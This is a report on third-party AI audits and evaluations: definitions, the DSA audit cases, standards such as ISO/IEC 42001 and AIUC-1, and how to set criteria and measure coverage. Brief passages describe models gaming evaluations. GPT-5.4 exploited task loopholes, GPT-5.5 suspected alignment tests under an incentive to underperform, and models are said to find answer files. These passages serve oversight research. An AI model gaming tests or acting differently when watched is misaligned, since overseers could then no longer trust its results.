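# Standards and peer review for third-party evaluation and audit of AI systems

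## What an AI audit is and who takes part in it

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or runs it, against written criteria. The auditor collects evidence, compares it with the criteria and reports a conclusion. People who cannot inspect the system themselves then rely on that conclusion. They might be employers thinking of buying software that ranks job applicants, or regulators responsible for video platforms.

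The law already requires such audits in some places. The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year. The audits cover the algorithms that recommend and moderate content. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as one of these search engines, so its search function is now subject to the audit requirement, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

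People who write about AI audits borrow most of their vocabulary from two older fields, accounting and product certification. Accountants follow the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose general standard for checking anything other than past financial information is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). People who test and certify products use the definitions in *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. The two vocabularies overlap but do not fully match, and AI researchers have added their own definitions.

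### The basic terms

A research group might test a company's tool for ranking job applicants by feeding it two thousand invented CVs and counting how often it shortlists women and men. This is an evaluation, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines broadly as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses an AI system or the organisation operating it. The paper proposes outside audits for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The hiring test produces one figure for women and one for men, but nobody has yet decided whether those figures are good enough.

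Verification is narrower and establishes whether a particular claim is true. If the vendor states that the tool never receives an applicant's age, a verifier can inspect the input data to confirm or refute this. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer's reported training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model.

An audit needs a requirement to measure against. ISO/IEC adds that the requirement must exist before the work starts, because otherwise the auditor cannot know what information to collect. Suppose a rule allows a tool's shortlisting rates for women and men to differ by no more than a set margin. An auditor can then gather evidence, apply the rule and report whether the tool meets it, probably using several evaluations and verifications. Brown (2026), of the audit firm BABL AI, remarks in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that nobody can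 audit the bare claim that a system is fair.

Assurance is the justified confidence that an audit gives the people who rely on it. An employer has very little assurance after reading only the vendor's brochure, and more after reading a competent audit report. How much more depends on what the auditor saw and did, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to express the difference.

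Certification is a third party's formal statement that something meets a standard. The third party issues a certificate only if the standard is met, whereas an audit can end in a long list of failures. The vendor of the hiring tool might hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, and still sell a biased tool, because that standard concerns the vendor's policies and risk procedures. Brown thinks such certificates are valuable but insists that they address a different question from an audit of the system's behaviour.

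Accreditation is formal recognition that an organisation is competent and impartial enough to check others for a particular task. A national accreditation body can accredit the firm that certified the vendor after examining that firm, but this gives the hiring tool itself no new approval.

### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC sorts checks by who performs them. The provider performs a first-party check. A second-party check is done by someone with an interest in using the product, such as a hospital that tries out a diagnostic tool before buying it. A third-party check is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product.

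First-party checks have advantages. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that developers have better access to the relevant material and that their internal methods were then more mature than any outsiders could offer. But a firm may judge itself more leniently than an outsider would. A buyer has good reason to be strict, though mainly about its own uses. The hospital will want to know how the tool performs on its own patients and may not care much about anyone else's.

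An external auditor is not always a third party. ISO/IEC still counts an audit as first-party if a consultant carries it out on the provider's behalf and under its control. Other definitions are looser. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the assessors be external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Taken literally, that definition would allow a colleague from another department to count as a third party.

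### The five roles

Sorting audits by party leaves out the people who commission an audit and those who read it. ISAE 3000 has a fuller list of five roles. Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024), produced under the Digital Services Act, illustrates them. It covers 28 August 2023 to 31 May 2024 and contains a report in which Google's management lists its own findings on compliance, followed by an assurance report from independent accountants.

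| Role | What this party does | In the YouTube audit |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Answers for the thing under examination | Google Ireland, the provider of YouTube |
| Measurer or evaluator | Applies the criteria and states the result | Google Ireland's management |
| Engaging party | Agrees the terms of the work with the auditor | Google Ireland |
| Practitioner | Gathers evidence and reaches an independent conclusion | The independent accountants |
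| Intended users | Make decisions on the strength of the result | Chiefly the European Commission, and readers of the public version |

Google fills three of the five roles. Accountants call this an attestation engagement, in which the company measures itself and the practitioner then checks its statement. In a direct engagement, the practitioner also does the measuring, as an auditor would by running their own test CVs through the hiring tool. The roles can also be divided among more parties. Brown describes a case in which a developer is the responsible party, a specialist technical firm does the measuring, and a regulator or corporate customer both commissions the audit and uses it.

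### When one body holds two roles

According to the IAASB, the practitioner cannot also be the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user. An auditor who was also responsible for the system would be assessing their own work. Accountants call milder forms of this problem the self-review threat. For example, a firm that designs a vendor's bias test and later audits the results has a motive not to find that the test was bad.

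An assurance report may serve the responsible party, but it must also be intended for at least one other reader. The IAASB lets a practitioner use the same methods for a report meant only for the responsible party, provided the report states that only that party may use it. A developer that quotes such a report in its advertising misrepresents private advice as public assurance.

The company under audit is allowed to be the engaging party as well, and this combination causes the most trouble in practice. For example, FTI Consulting audited the social network X in the first round of Digital Services Act audits. Nineteen services published reports in that round, and FTI was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to fundamental rights or public health. X declined to implement the recommendations on those duties. It hired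 a different firm, BDO, for the next round, as Albert (2025) recounts in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, to withhold a conclusion on any obligation that the European Commission is already investigating. The Commission was investigating X, and BDO withheld its conclusions on the obligations under investigation.

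Albert reads X's change of auditor as an attempt to start over. The evidence for that motive is circumstantial. The law does not oblige a platform to keep its auditor, some other EU regimes even require periodic rotation, and AliExpress changed auditors in the same round. X had said it rejected FTI's recommendations because of the open investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. Whatever X intended, the arrangement has a weakness, because a company that chooses its next auditor can choose a more cautious one, and every auditor hoping for repeat business knows this.

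The accountants' standard, ISAE 3000, did not prevent this outcome either. BDO (2025) states that it conducted the new audit under that standard. KPMG, itself one of the auditors, compared the first-round reports and found that 17 used the standard and two did not, one of them FTI's report on X. FTI's audit was therefore the harsher of the two and BDO's the more reticent, even though only BDO used the standard. One case proves little about auditors generally, but it suggests that an audit can leave its readers without an answer even when roles are correctly separated.

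### Three borderline cases

A university runs a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, on a commercial model through the interface open to any customer, without the developer's involvement. The university is a third party and the work is an evaluation, so it can safely be called a third-party evaluation. If the researchers are trying to reproduce a score that the developer has published, it is also a verification. Whether it could be an audit depends on the definition. The ISO/IEC definition would allow it if the researchers had fixed a requirement beforehand, because that definition does not require the developer's cooperation. ISAE 3000 requires the practitioner to agree terms with an engaging party, and here there is none. Brundage and colleagues reserve "frontier AI audit" for work based on deep access to non-public information. They grant that outside tests have value but doubt that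 public material is enough, since it rarely reveals whether a developer softened or withheld its bad results.

The second case is a red-teaming contractor, a firm that deliberately attacks a model to find out how it fails. The developer pays the contractor, but payment alone doesn't make the work first-party, because platforms also pay for their Digital Services Act audits. For ISO/IEC, the test is who controls the work. If the developer picks the targets, sets the timetable and decides whether to share the findings, the contractor is effectively part of the developer's staff. If the contractor sets its own plan and can publish whatever it finds, it can fairly claim to be a third party. Many arrangements probably fall somewhere between, since developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, as Brundage and colleagues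 observe. In all these arrangements the work is an evaluation, and it becomes an audit only if the contractor also judges the model against stated criteria and reports a conclusion.

Government testers are the hardest to classify. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release, and according to Brundage and colleagues this testing found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Most people would call these institutes third parties. ISO/IEC, however, lists regulators that implement consumer-protection law as examples of second parties, because they represent the interests of users, and it also lists central government purchasing bodies. By that description, an institute that tests a model so that ministries can decide whether to buy it would be a second party, though one that only does research might not be. Whether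 the tester is a second or third party matters less than the kind of work it does. A search for dangerous behaviour is an evaluation, even when a government does it, until somebody states the requirement that the model had to meet.

### Audit or assurance

Authors disagree about how to distinguish an audit from assurance. Accountants use assurance engagements as the broader category. For the IAASB, it includes audits of financial statements, reviews, and engagements on other subjects, and the subject can be a process or a result. Brundage and colleagues' usage is compatible with this, since they describe an audit as an activity that provides assurance.

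Kim and colleagues distinguish audit from assurance. In their usage, an audit examines a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, and looks for failures to comply. Assurance covers the building process as well as the outcomes, continues throughout the system's life and aims to improve it. They applied their assurance method to a document-tagging tool in a private company and a housing-allocation tool in a public agency. They acknowledge that much of what they call assurance is called "audit" by other researchers.

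Both camps agree that assurance is the broader notion, but they disagree about whether an audit may examine process, take place before deployment, and help the developer. On process, the narrow usage fits existing practice badly, since the Digital Services Act calls its yearly checks audits and Brown describes most of their requirements as procedural. On help, Kim and colleagues have a reasonable aim, but an assessor who works continuously with a developer to reduce risks and later judges the outcome is partly reviewing their own advice. Recommendations alone are not much of a problem. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains that auditors under the Act must make them whenever their opinion is not positive.

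### What to ask of an audit

A report's title reveals little about the audit, so readers have to ask what criteria the auditor used. Where no agreed standard exists, NTIA considers disclosure of scope and method critical, because readers otherwise cannot compare one audit with another.

An audit's scope can be limited by date or by product function. The YouTube audit covers the period up to 31 May 2024, so it offers no assurance about a recommendation algorithm that Google changed in June 2024. For ChatGPT, the audit duty applies to the search function, and it is not yet clear how much of the rest of the product auditors will examine.

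X told its auditor, FTI, that a separate assessment of its data-related risks existed, but did not provide it. Readers of an audit should want to know about such gaps, and whether the auditor examined the underlying records or only the company's description of them.

Google notes in its *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) that the Digital Services Act requires each platform to undergo the audit at its own expense.

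Financial auditors have a regulator that can fine them. Albert notes that in November 2025 the UK regulator fined BDO £6.5 million over faked audit evidence, in a matter unconnected with X. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues were still asking policymakers in January 2026 to create an "auditor of auditors".

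## The criteria an audit measures against

An auditor's criteria may come from a law, a standards body, a contract or the audited company itself. ISAE 3000, the accountants' general standard, permits all of these. But before taking on the work, the auditor must establish that the criteria are suitable and will be available to the report's intended users.

### Five tests of suitable criteria

ISAE 3000 sets five tests for whether criteria are suitable. Criteria are relevant if they produce information that helps the intended users make decisions. They are complete if they omit nothing that could reasonably change those decisions. They are reliable if different practitioners would get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. They are neutral if they do not bias the result, and understandable if the intended users can understand the result.

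Take the criterion "the model is safe", and compare it with a more precise one for an imaginary assistant that answers health questions:

> When an adult asks version 4.1 of the assistant for the maximum daily dose of any of 200 listed non-prescription medicines, no more than one answer in 1,000 may give a dose above the limit on the official label. The auditor must establish this with 95% confidence, using questions the developer has not seen, and two pharmacists must grade every answer.

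| Test | "The model is safe" | The dosage criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Everyone cares about safety, but a pharmacy chain learns nothing about its own risks | Helps the chain decide whether to let customers ask about doses |
| Completeness | Nobody can tell what is missing, because the criterion lists no harms, users or uses | Covers overdoses from 200 medicines, but not children's doses or drug interactions |
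| Reliability | One auditor looks for bomb-making instructions and another for medical errors, so they may disagree without either being wrong | Two auditors should get similar results if they choose their questions in the same way |
| Neutrality | Whoever defines "safe" can pick a definition that the model already meets | The dose limits come from official labels, but a developer who drew up the list could leave out awkward medicines |
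| Understandability | Easy to read, but a parent and a defence ministry will understand different things by it | A pharmacist can follow it, though a customer may need help with "95% confidence" |

The dosage criterion also determines how many answers the auditor needs to test. To show an error rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about 3,000 answers with no overdoses. In a sample of 5,000, the assistant can make one such mistake and still pass, but not two. An auditor who tested 500 answers and found no mistakes could only rule out error rates above roughly 0.6%. These figures assume that the questions are an independent sample of what people really ask, so ten rewordings of one question about aspirin should not count as ten independent questions.

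Even so, an assistant that refused to answer anything would pass. A buyer who wants useful answers needs a second criterion, perhaps that the assistant gives the correct limit at least 95% of the time. Making a criterion precise also doesn't determine how much harm is acceptable. If users ask a million of these questions a month, an assistant that only just meets the first criterion will recommend 1,000 overdoses in that time, and none of the five tests covers whether that is too many.

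The criterion should be public, but the test questions should be kept private, because a developer who has them can train the model on the answers. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, call this problem leakage. They cite FrontierMath, a set of mathematics questions from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI secretly had access to the questions and many of the answers, and they argue that such access can spoil a benchmark even if nobody trains on it. Governments' AI institutes have been looking for a similar compromise on disclosure. In an article summarised by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the Canadian institute argues that evaluators should state their purpose and methods clearly but withhold sensitive datasets.

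### How a company manages AI: ISO/IEC 42001

People use the word "standard" for requirements on how a company is managed, how a system behaves and how evaluators work. A company that advertises compliance with "AI safety standards" could mean any of these.

ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard published in December 2023, requires an organisation to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat its risks, and consider how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. The organisation must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and keep improving. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality and information for users. The organisation selects the controls that its risk assessment calls for and justifies leaving out the others.

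The standard sets no maximum error rate for any product. In principle, the maker of the health assistant could record that one answer in 50 recommends an overdose, have a senior manager accept the risk, and keep its certificate. A good certifier would question that decision but could not cite a limit in the standard.

Management standards are still useful despite this limit on what the certificate means, because a company with sound procedures should test each new version before release, whereas a test of version 4.1 provides no evidence about version 4.2. Manheim and colleagues also argue that some faults are invisible in a finished model. For example, an attacker who tampers with the training data may leave no trace that testers can find, so somebody has to examine how the developer obtained and handled the data. They compare this with medicines and nuclear power, where inspectors oversee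 the whole design process because they cannot judge safety from the end result alone.

### How a system behaves: AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as issuing refunds or editing files with little supervision. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that connects certification with insurance, created it. According to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, the standard addresses data privacy, security, safety, reliability and societal risks, and certification combines adversarial testing with a structured audit. AIUC does the testing, which involves trying to provoke the agent into misbehaving, and repeats it every quarter. An audit firm chosen by the vendor examines the vendor's controls. BSI, the British standards and certification body, is one such firm, and its audit covers governance, policies, processes and operational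 controls. AIUC-1 is therefore partly a management standard, but its technical testing distinguishes it from ISO/IEC 42001.

Vendors can pair AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, matters such as privacy and availability. Corporate software buyers commonly ask for a SOC 2 report. A clean report might give a buyer confidence that only authorised staff can read an agent's conversations with customers, but it would not show whether the agent invents refund policies, a kind of failure that AIUC's tests might catch.

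A vendor could still pass and do harm. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit, with which tools and in which setting. It could certify a customer-service agent that can only look up orders, then sell a version that can also issue refunds. The certificate would be genuine, but the tests would not have covered refunds, the riskier function. Retesting every quarter is much better than testing once, but a faulty update released the day after a test could go unnoticed for almost three months.

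### How evaluators work: the government network and AEF-1

The remaining kind of standard applies to the people doing the testing. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued guidance for third-party evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Nine countries and the European Union belong to this network of government AI institutes, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until it shifted its focus to the science of evaluation. The guidance covers tests that software grades, and it assumes that the evaluator is using existing tests rather than writing new ones.

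The network wants evaluators to begin by writing down why they are testing and exactly what they intend to measure. It gives the example of a hiring tool. One employer may worry most about missing strong candidates and another about shortlisting weak ones, and a single accuracy score would not measure either problem very well.

Elicitation is the process of adjusting prompts and settings to draw out a model's capabilities. Evaluators who adjust the prompts on the same questions that produce the final score usually get an inflated score, and the network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets. Evaluators experiment by hand on a few questions, typically two to five, then adjust the prompts on 70–80% of the total and keep the remaining 20–30% unseen until the final run. These proportions are a rule of thumb,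 and the share used for adjusting prompts can be smaller when the set of questions is very large.

Evaluators should also keep full logs, record the model version and settings, report statistical uncertainty, and read transcripts to check for cheating, such as the model finding an answer file left in the test environment. If another model grades the answers, evaluators should compare a representative sample of its grades with human judgements. Grading this way could greatly reduce the work of applying the dosage criterion, which otherwise requires two pharmacists to read at least 3,000 answers each.

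The guidance leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, and tests of propensity, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also leaves out the interpretation of results, so an evaluator could follow every recommendation and report that a model answers 90% of a set of virology questions correctly without saying whether that score is cause for concern. The developer could then release the model without contradicting the report.

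AEF-1 deals with the conditions under which evaluators work. Conrad Stosz and colleagues wrote it in 2025 for the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, and its full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise its requirements:

- technical access, which means at least the freedom to put open-ended queries to the model and ideally a view of its internal workings;
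- enough computing power for repeated and exploratory tests;
- enough time for a thorough assessment;
- control by the evaluator over scope, methods and the presentation of results;
- transparency about methods.

AEF-1 makes an unwelcome finding more likely to emerge, but its conditions do not oblige the developer or anyone else to act on it. Adan and colleagues raise a different limitation, that AEF-1 presupposes an evaluator who already has enough access to be assessed. In three joint testing exercises by the government network, they found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from annotating data to designing tasks, but no document shows it running a model. Checking each evaluation against AEF-1's minimum conditions would not explain why some institutes never get to run an evaluation.

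Evaluators had a large part in writing AEF-1. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, an announcement of the forum's launch, lists speakers from METR, RAND and SecureBio, all of which evaluate AI models. Evaluators presumably benefit from generous access, so the neutrality test applies to their standard as well as to anything developers write.

### Guidance from the developers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI companies, describes three purposes for outside work in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Confirmation means checking the developer's own evaluations, for example by rerunning a test whose result fell just short of a danger threshold. Robustness work tests the same safety claims with the outsider's own methods. Supplementation provides expertise or staff the developer lacks. By the ISO/IEC reasoning about who controls the work, supplementation will often be first-party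 help.

The forum says its report describes current and emerging practice among member firms and does not prescribe standards, which it believes do not yet exist. In a confirmatory assessment, the criteria are largely the developer's own. Outsiders can make valuable findings, such as that a test meant to measure the ability to make a weapon instead measures general microbiology knowledge. But they work within the developer's framework and may never ask whether its danger threshold is set at the right level.

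OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators state whether they are estimating what a model can do at its best, comparing models under equal conditions, or testing safeguards. Each purpose needs a different harness, the surrounding software that gives a model its tools, memory and chances to retry. Results also depend on how many tokens, the units of text that a model processes, the test allows. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the limit in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising.

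One of OpenAI's examples shows how easily a criterion that seems precise can fail the reliability test. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting loopholes in the tasks, and discounting these reduced the estimate to about six hours. If a rule required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above eight hours, whether GPT-5.4 needed them would depend on how the evaluator treated cheating, so the rule would have to specify this in advance.

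OpenAI deserves credit for emphasizing the strongest performance a model can give, since a developer that wanted its models to look harmless would prefer weak tests. Some of its advice also suits the company. It asks evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, and warns that an excessive budget in safeguard tests can exaggerate a danger. Both points are defensible, but an independent standard-setter would want to examine them. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents the playbook's list of disclosures as a foundation for common standards.

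Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) addresses how outsiders should test a model's propensities, which the playbook does not try to settle. It describes a safety evaluation as measuring a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm and how severe the harm would be, rather than the model's specific capabilities. A user with no harmful intent can still be harmed, for example by a bad answer about the right dose of a drug. Anthropic also concedes that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built.

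The forum, OpenAI and Anthropic could all help auditors measure more reliably. But neither OpenAI's disclosures nor the forum's three functions include a common pass mark, so a developer could adopt them all and still decide for itself how much risk to accept.

### Whether fixed standards age too quickly

Manheim and colleagues think the current way of writing standards can do active harm. Standards multiply, contradict one another and fall out of date, and no body has the authority to declare one obsolete. Someone trying to follow all the standards and guidance above, including ISAE 3000 and SOC 2, would already have to reconcile nine sets of advice or requirements.

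Part of their case is that AI systems change quickly. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and gained the ability to interpret and generate images, so an audit standard written for the original product would have missed much of the updated one. New uses can also make a standard outdated even when the model stays the same. In early 2023, programs such as AutoGPT linked several instances of a model together to pursue plans. Developers had assumed that models that only produced text could not carry out multi-stage projects, and no internal audit had tested for this risk.

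They therefore propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board, modelled on bodies in accounting, aviation, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. The board would keep revising audit standards with input from developers, regulators, the public and people harmed by AI systems. They also want audits that a company can fail, and want auditors to report a serious fault even if the developer fixes it before release. Otherwise, they argue, the audit becomes part of product development, and outsiders never learn that the company built an unsafe system.

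The complaint about the number of standards is only partly fair. ISO/IEC 42001 and the government network's guidance do different jobs, so merging them would not help. Manheim and colleagues accept that different models and applications need different standards. Their point about speed is stronger, but it applies to some parts of a standard more than others. The limit on overdoses could last for years, because it depends on medicine labels. The test questions and the methods of getting the best performance out of a model would become outdated much faster. A standard-setter could keep the requirement stable and revise the tests often.

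Frequent revision can make audit results hard to compare, because a pass under this year's rules may mean something different from a pass under last year's. When METR expanded its set of tasks and changed its testing software, it announced the change and re-evaluated models under the new setup so that readers could still compare them. A standards board would need to do something similar, and would also need protection from capture by the companies it deals with. Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that industries have captured standard-setters elsewhere, and a board on which developers play an active part would run the same risk.

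### Whether it is too early for standards

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science of loss of control is too young for audits. Loss of control is the danger that AI systems undermine human control or seize it altogether. She says researchers have no settled way to measure this risk, and companies' claims about it are too general to confirm or refute. Good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught a model to do well on those tests.

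An experiment described by OpenAI supports her doubts. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform by letting it learn that high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none of the comparison samples. An auditor could easily write a criterion such as "the model does not deliberately underperform", but could not be sure how the model behaves when it suspects nothing.

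Cotra wants outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence first and to publish as much of it as they can. Companies could then copy what works for their competitors, independent scientists could join the discussion, and readers could tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones. She accepts that investigators will never publish everything. For its own investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR published an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code.

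Others share her doubts. When Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their work with outside evaluators, Huo (2026) reported widespread questions about the state of the science in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. These doubts don't apply to the hiring tool or the health assistant, because people already know how to count shortlisting rates and overdoses. Even for loss of control, some claims are simple enough to check. If a developer states that it monitors all of its internal AI agents, an auditor can look for unmonitored ones without knowing how much monitoring is enough. Cotra considers verification a valuable role for outsiders, but she objects that companies seldom make claims this specific and that confirming a few of them would provide little evidence about the overall danger.

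A harder problem for her proposal is that companies may not publish. Auditors could help, because criteria for disclosure need much less science than criteria for safety. An auditor could check whether a developer's report identifies the model tested, the harness, the budget and the checks for cheating, all of which are on OpenAI's list. A company with a dangerous model could pass that audit, but outsiders would have better evidence that the model was dangerous.

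Cotra also expects that the industry will eventually need common technical standards, enforced internationally. She differs from Manheim and colleagues mainly on timing. They would set up the board while the science is still unsettled, because waiting for proof of a particular abuse before testing for it makes risk assessment purely reactive. But they share her worry about bad tests, and warn that a developer that repeatedly runs its models against simple audits could end up training them to deceive.

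## Which harms an audit covers

An auditor can apply a precise criterion correctly and still overlook most of the ways a system could hurt people. The dosage criterion for the health assistant, for instance, would not detect leaks of medical records. Coverage is the share of the relevant harms, users and uses that an audit examined. It differs from scope, which is what the audit set out to examine, so an audit with a narrow scope can complete everything it planned and still have low coverage.

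### Why accuracy cannot stand in for coverage

In a hypothetical example, a hospital's chatbot asks each arriving patient about their symptoms, writes a summary for a nurse, and rates the patient as urgent or routine. The hospital compares the chatbot's ratings of 10,000 patients with those of experienced nurses. The ratings agree for 9,500 patients, so the vendor advertises 95% accuracy.

The nurses considered 500 of the 10,000 patients urgent. A chatbot that rated every patient as routine would therefore also be 95% accurate, although it would miss every urgent case. The hospital's chatbot does better than that, but much less so for patients who speak limited English:

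| | Fluent English | Limited English | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 9,400 | 600 | 10,000 |
| Wrong ratings | 380 (4%) | 120 (20%) | 500 (5%) |
| Urgent patients | 470 | 30 | 500 |
| Urgent patients rated as routine | 47 (10%) | 12 (40%) | 59 (12%) |

The chatbot's 20% error rate for patients with limited English barely shows in the overall figure because the group is so small. If the chatbot had rated all 600 of these patients correctly, its overall accuracy would have risen only from 95% to 96.2%.

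An auditor should be careful with the 40% figure, which comes from 30 urgent patients. The true rate could plausibly be between 23% and 59%. Testing another 10,000 patients as they arrive would add only about 30 urgent ones, so the auditor would do better to look for urgent patients specifically.

Accuracy also doesn't measure harms unrelated to ratings. For example, the chatbot could rate a patient correctly and then show her answers to the next person in the queue.

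### Counting and weighting the gaps

Suppose the hospital now hires an auditor and wants to know how much of the risk the audit covers. It draws up a table with one cell for each combination of six harms, two groups of patients and two stages of use, which makes 24 cells. In the first stage the patient talks to the chatbot, and in the second the nurse reads the summary.

A dangerous omission might be that the chatbot fails to ask about chest pain or to mention it to the nurse. Manipulation would include pressing a patient to go home. A security failure would include obeying instructions that somebody typed into the chat to hijack the system. Over-reliance means staff accept the chatbot's work without checking on the patient themselves.

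The hospital weights each cell by severity times likelihood, both scored from 1 to 5. Dangerous omissions score 5 for severity. Their likelihood is 1 for fluent speakers and 4 for patients with limited English, in line with the share of urgent cases the chatbot missed in each group.

| Harm | Fluent: conversation | Fluent: handover to nurse | Limited English: conversation | Limited English: handover to nurse |
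|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal error rates | 3, tested | 4, tested | 12, untested | 16, untested |
| Dangerous omissions | 5, tested | 5, tested | 20, untested | 20, untested |
| Privacy leaks | 4, tested | 2, tested | 4, tested | 2, tested |
| Manipulation | 2, tested | 1, tested | 2, tested | 1, tested |
| Security | 4, tested | 2, tested | 4, tested | 2, tested |
| Over-reliance by staff | 1, tested | 12, untested | 2, tested | 20, untested |

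The auditor tested 18 of the 24 cells, so the plain share is 75%. But those cells carry only 50 of the 150 points of risk weight, so the weighted share is 33%.

A plain share is also easy to inflate. If the auditor split the security row into five kinds of attack and tested them all, the share would rise to 34 of 40 cells, or 85%, without any new work on patients with limited English. The weighted share would stay the same, provided the new rows divided the old row's weight between them.

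The weights are partly guesswork, because they depend on the likelihood of harms that nobody has tested. An auditor who wants a flattering result could guess low. The auditor can address this by publishing the weights, so that a reader who disagrees can change them and redo the sum.

A real table would need more columns. The assurance method of Kim and colleagues covers leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities. They argue that existing tools often concentrate too much on technical stages and technical staff. An auditor who interviewed only the chatbot's programmers would probably not learn how tired nurses use it on a night shift.

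### Published lists of harms

Auditors can borrow the rows of such a table from a published taxonomy, but Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that no taxonomy of social impacts is widely accepted. They rejected some taxonomies as too detailed to use, some as too general, and others for covering only model behaviour.

Reuel and colleagues chose a 2023 list by Irene Solaiman and colleagues, which has seven categories for a model considered apart from any particular use: bias and representational harm, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of people who label data and moderate content. For the hospital, the list would cover the unequal error rates and the privacy leaks. It has no category for security, and it excludes nurses' over-reliance on the system because that harm depends on how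 people use it. Solaiman and colleagues have a second level for effects on people and society, including trust and inequality, but Reuel and colleagues left it out of their study.

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry and academic consortium MLCommons, is closer to a list of forbidden content. Its first full version has twelve hazard categories: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property, sexual content, and specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice. These categories are sensible for a public chatbot, but they concern what a model writes in reply to a prompt. A summary that leaves out chest pain contains nothing hateful, criminal or private, so the benchmark would probably miss the hospital's most serious harm.

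A third kind of list, from engineering, starts from the ways that parts of a system fail to work together. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, blame integration failures in particular: Boeing deployed updated control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked the training to counter its errors. They draw on a list of four common faults in aerospace systems: steps happen in the wrong order, safety margins shrink when someone adds or removes a part, nobody alerts the right people to a fault, and an unfamiliar input produces an unexpected output. This list suits the handover to the nurse well, but it is little help with a chatbot whose parts work together as planned and that still serves some patients worse than others.

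Each of the three lists starts with a different aspect of a model (its social effects, its words, or its connections), so an auditor who relies on only one will miss the harms it omits. Even together, the lists don't clearly include manipulation. The hospital would have to begin with what could go wrong for its own patients, then use the published lists to check for anything it forgot.

### What evaluators examine in practice

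Reuel and colleagues measured how often developers and outsiders report on the seven categories. They collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They scored each report from 0 (no information) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation properly).

| Category | Developers' release reports with no information | Third-party entries in the dataset |
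|---|---|---|
| Bias and representational harm | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

One paper can account for several entries if it tests several models, but the imbalance is still large. Just over half of all third-party entries concern sensitive content, such as hate speech. One developer told the researchers that this category is easier to define and measure than the others. Another interviewee said companies focus on toxic output because it threatens their reputation.

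Third parties scored much higher for detail, averaging 2.64 against 0.77 for developers. Part of that gap comes from how the researchers chose and scored the reports. A developer's report scored zero for every category it omitted, but the researchers found third-party papers by searching for the categories, so those papers nearly always contained something to score. The scores also measure how fully a report describes an evaluation, so a detailed description of a bad test could score 3.

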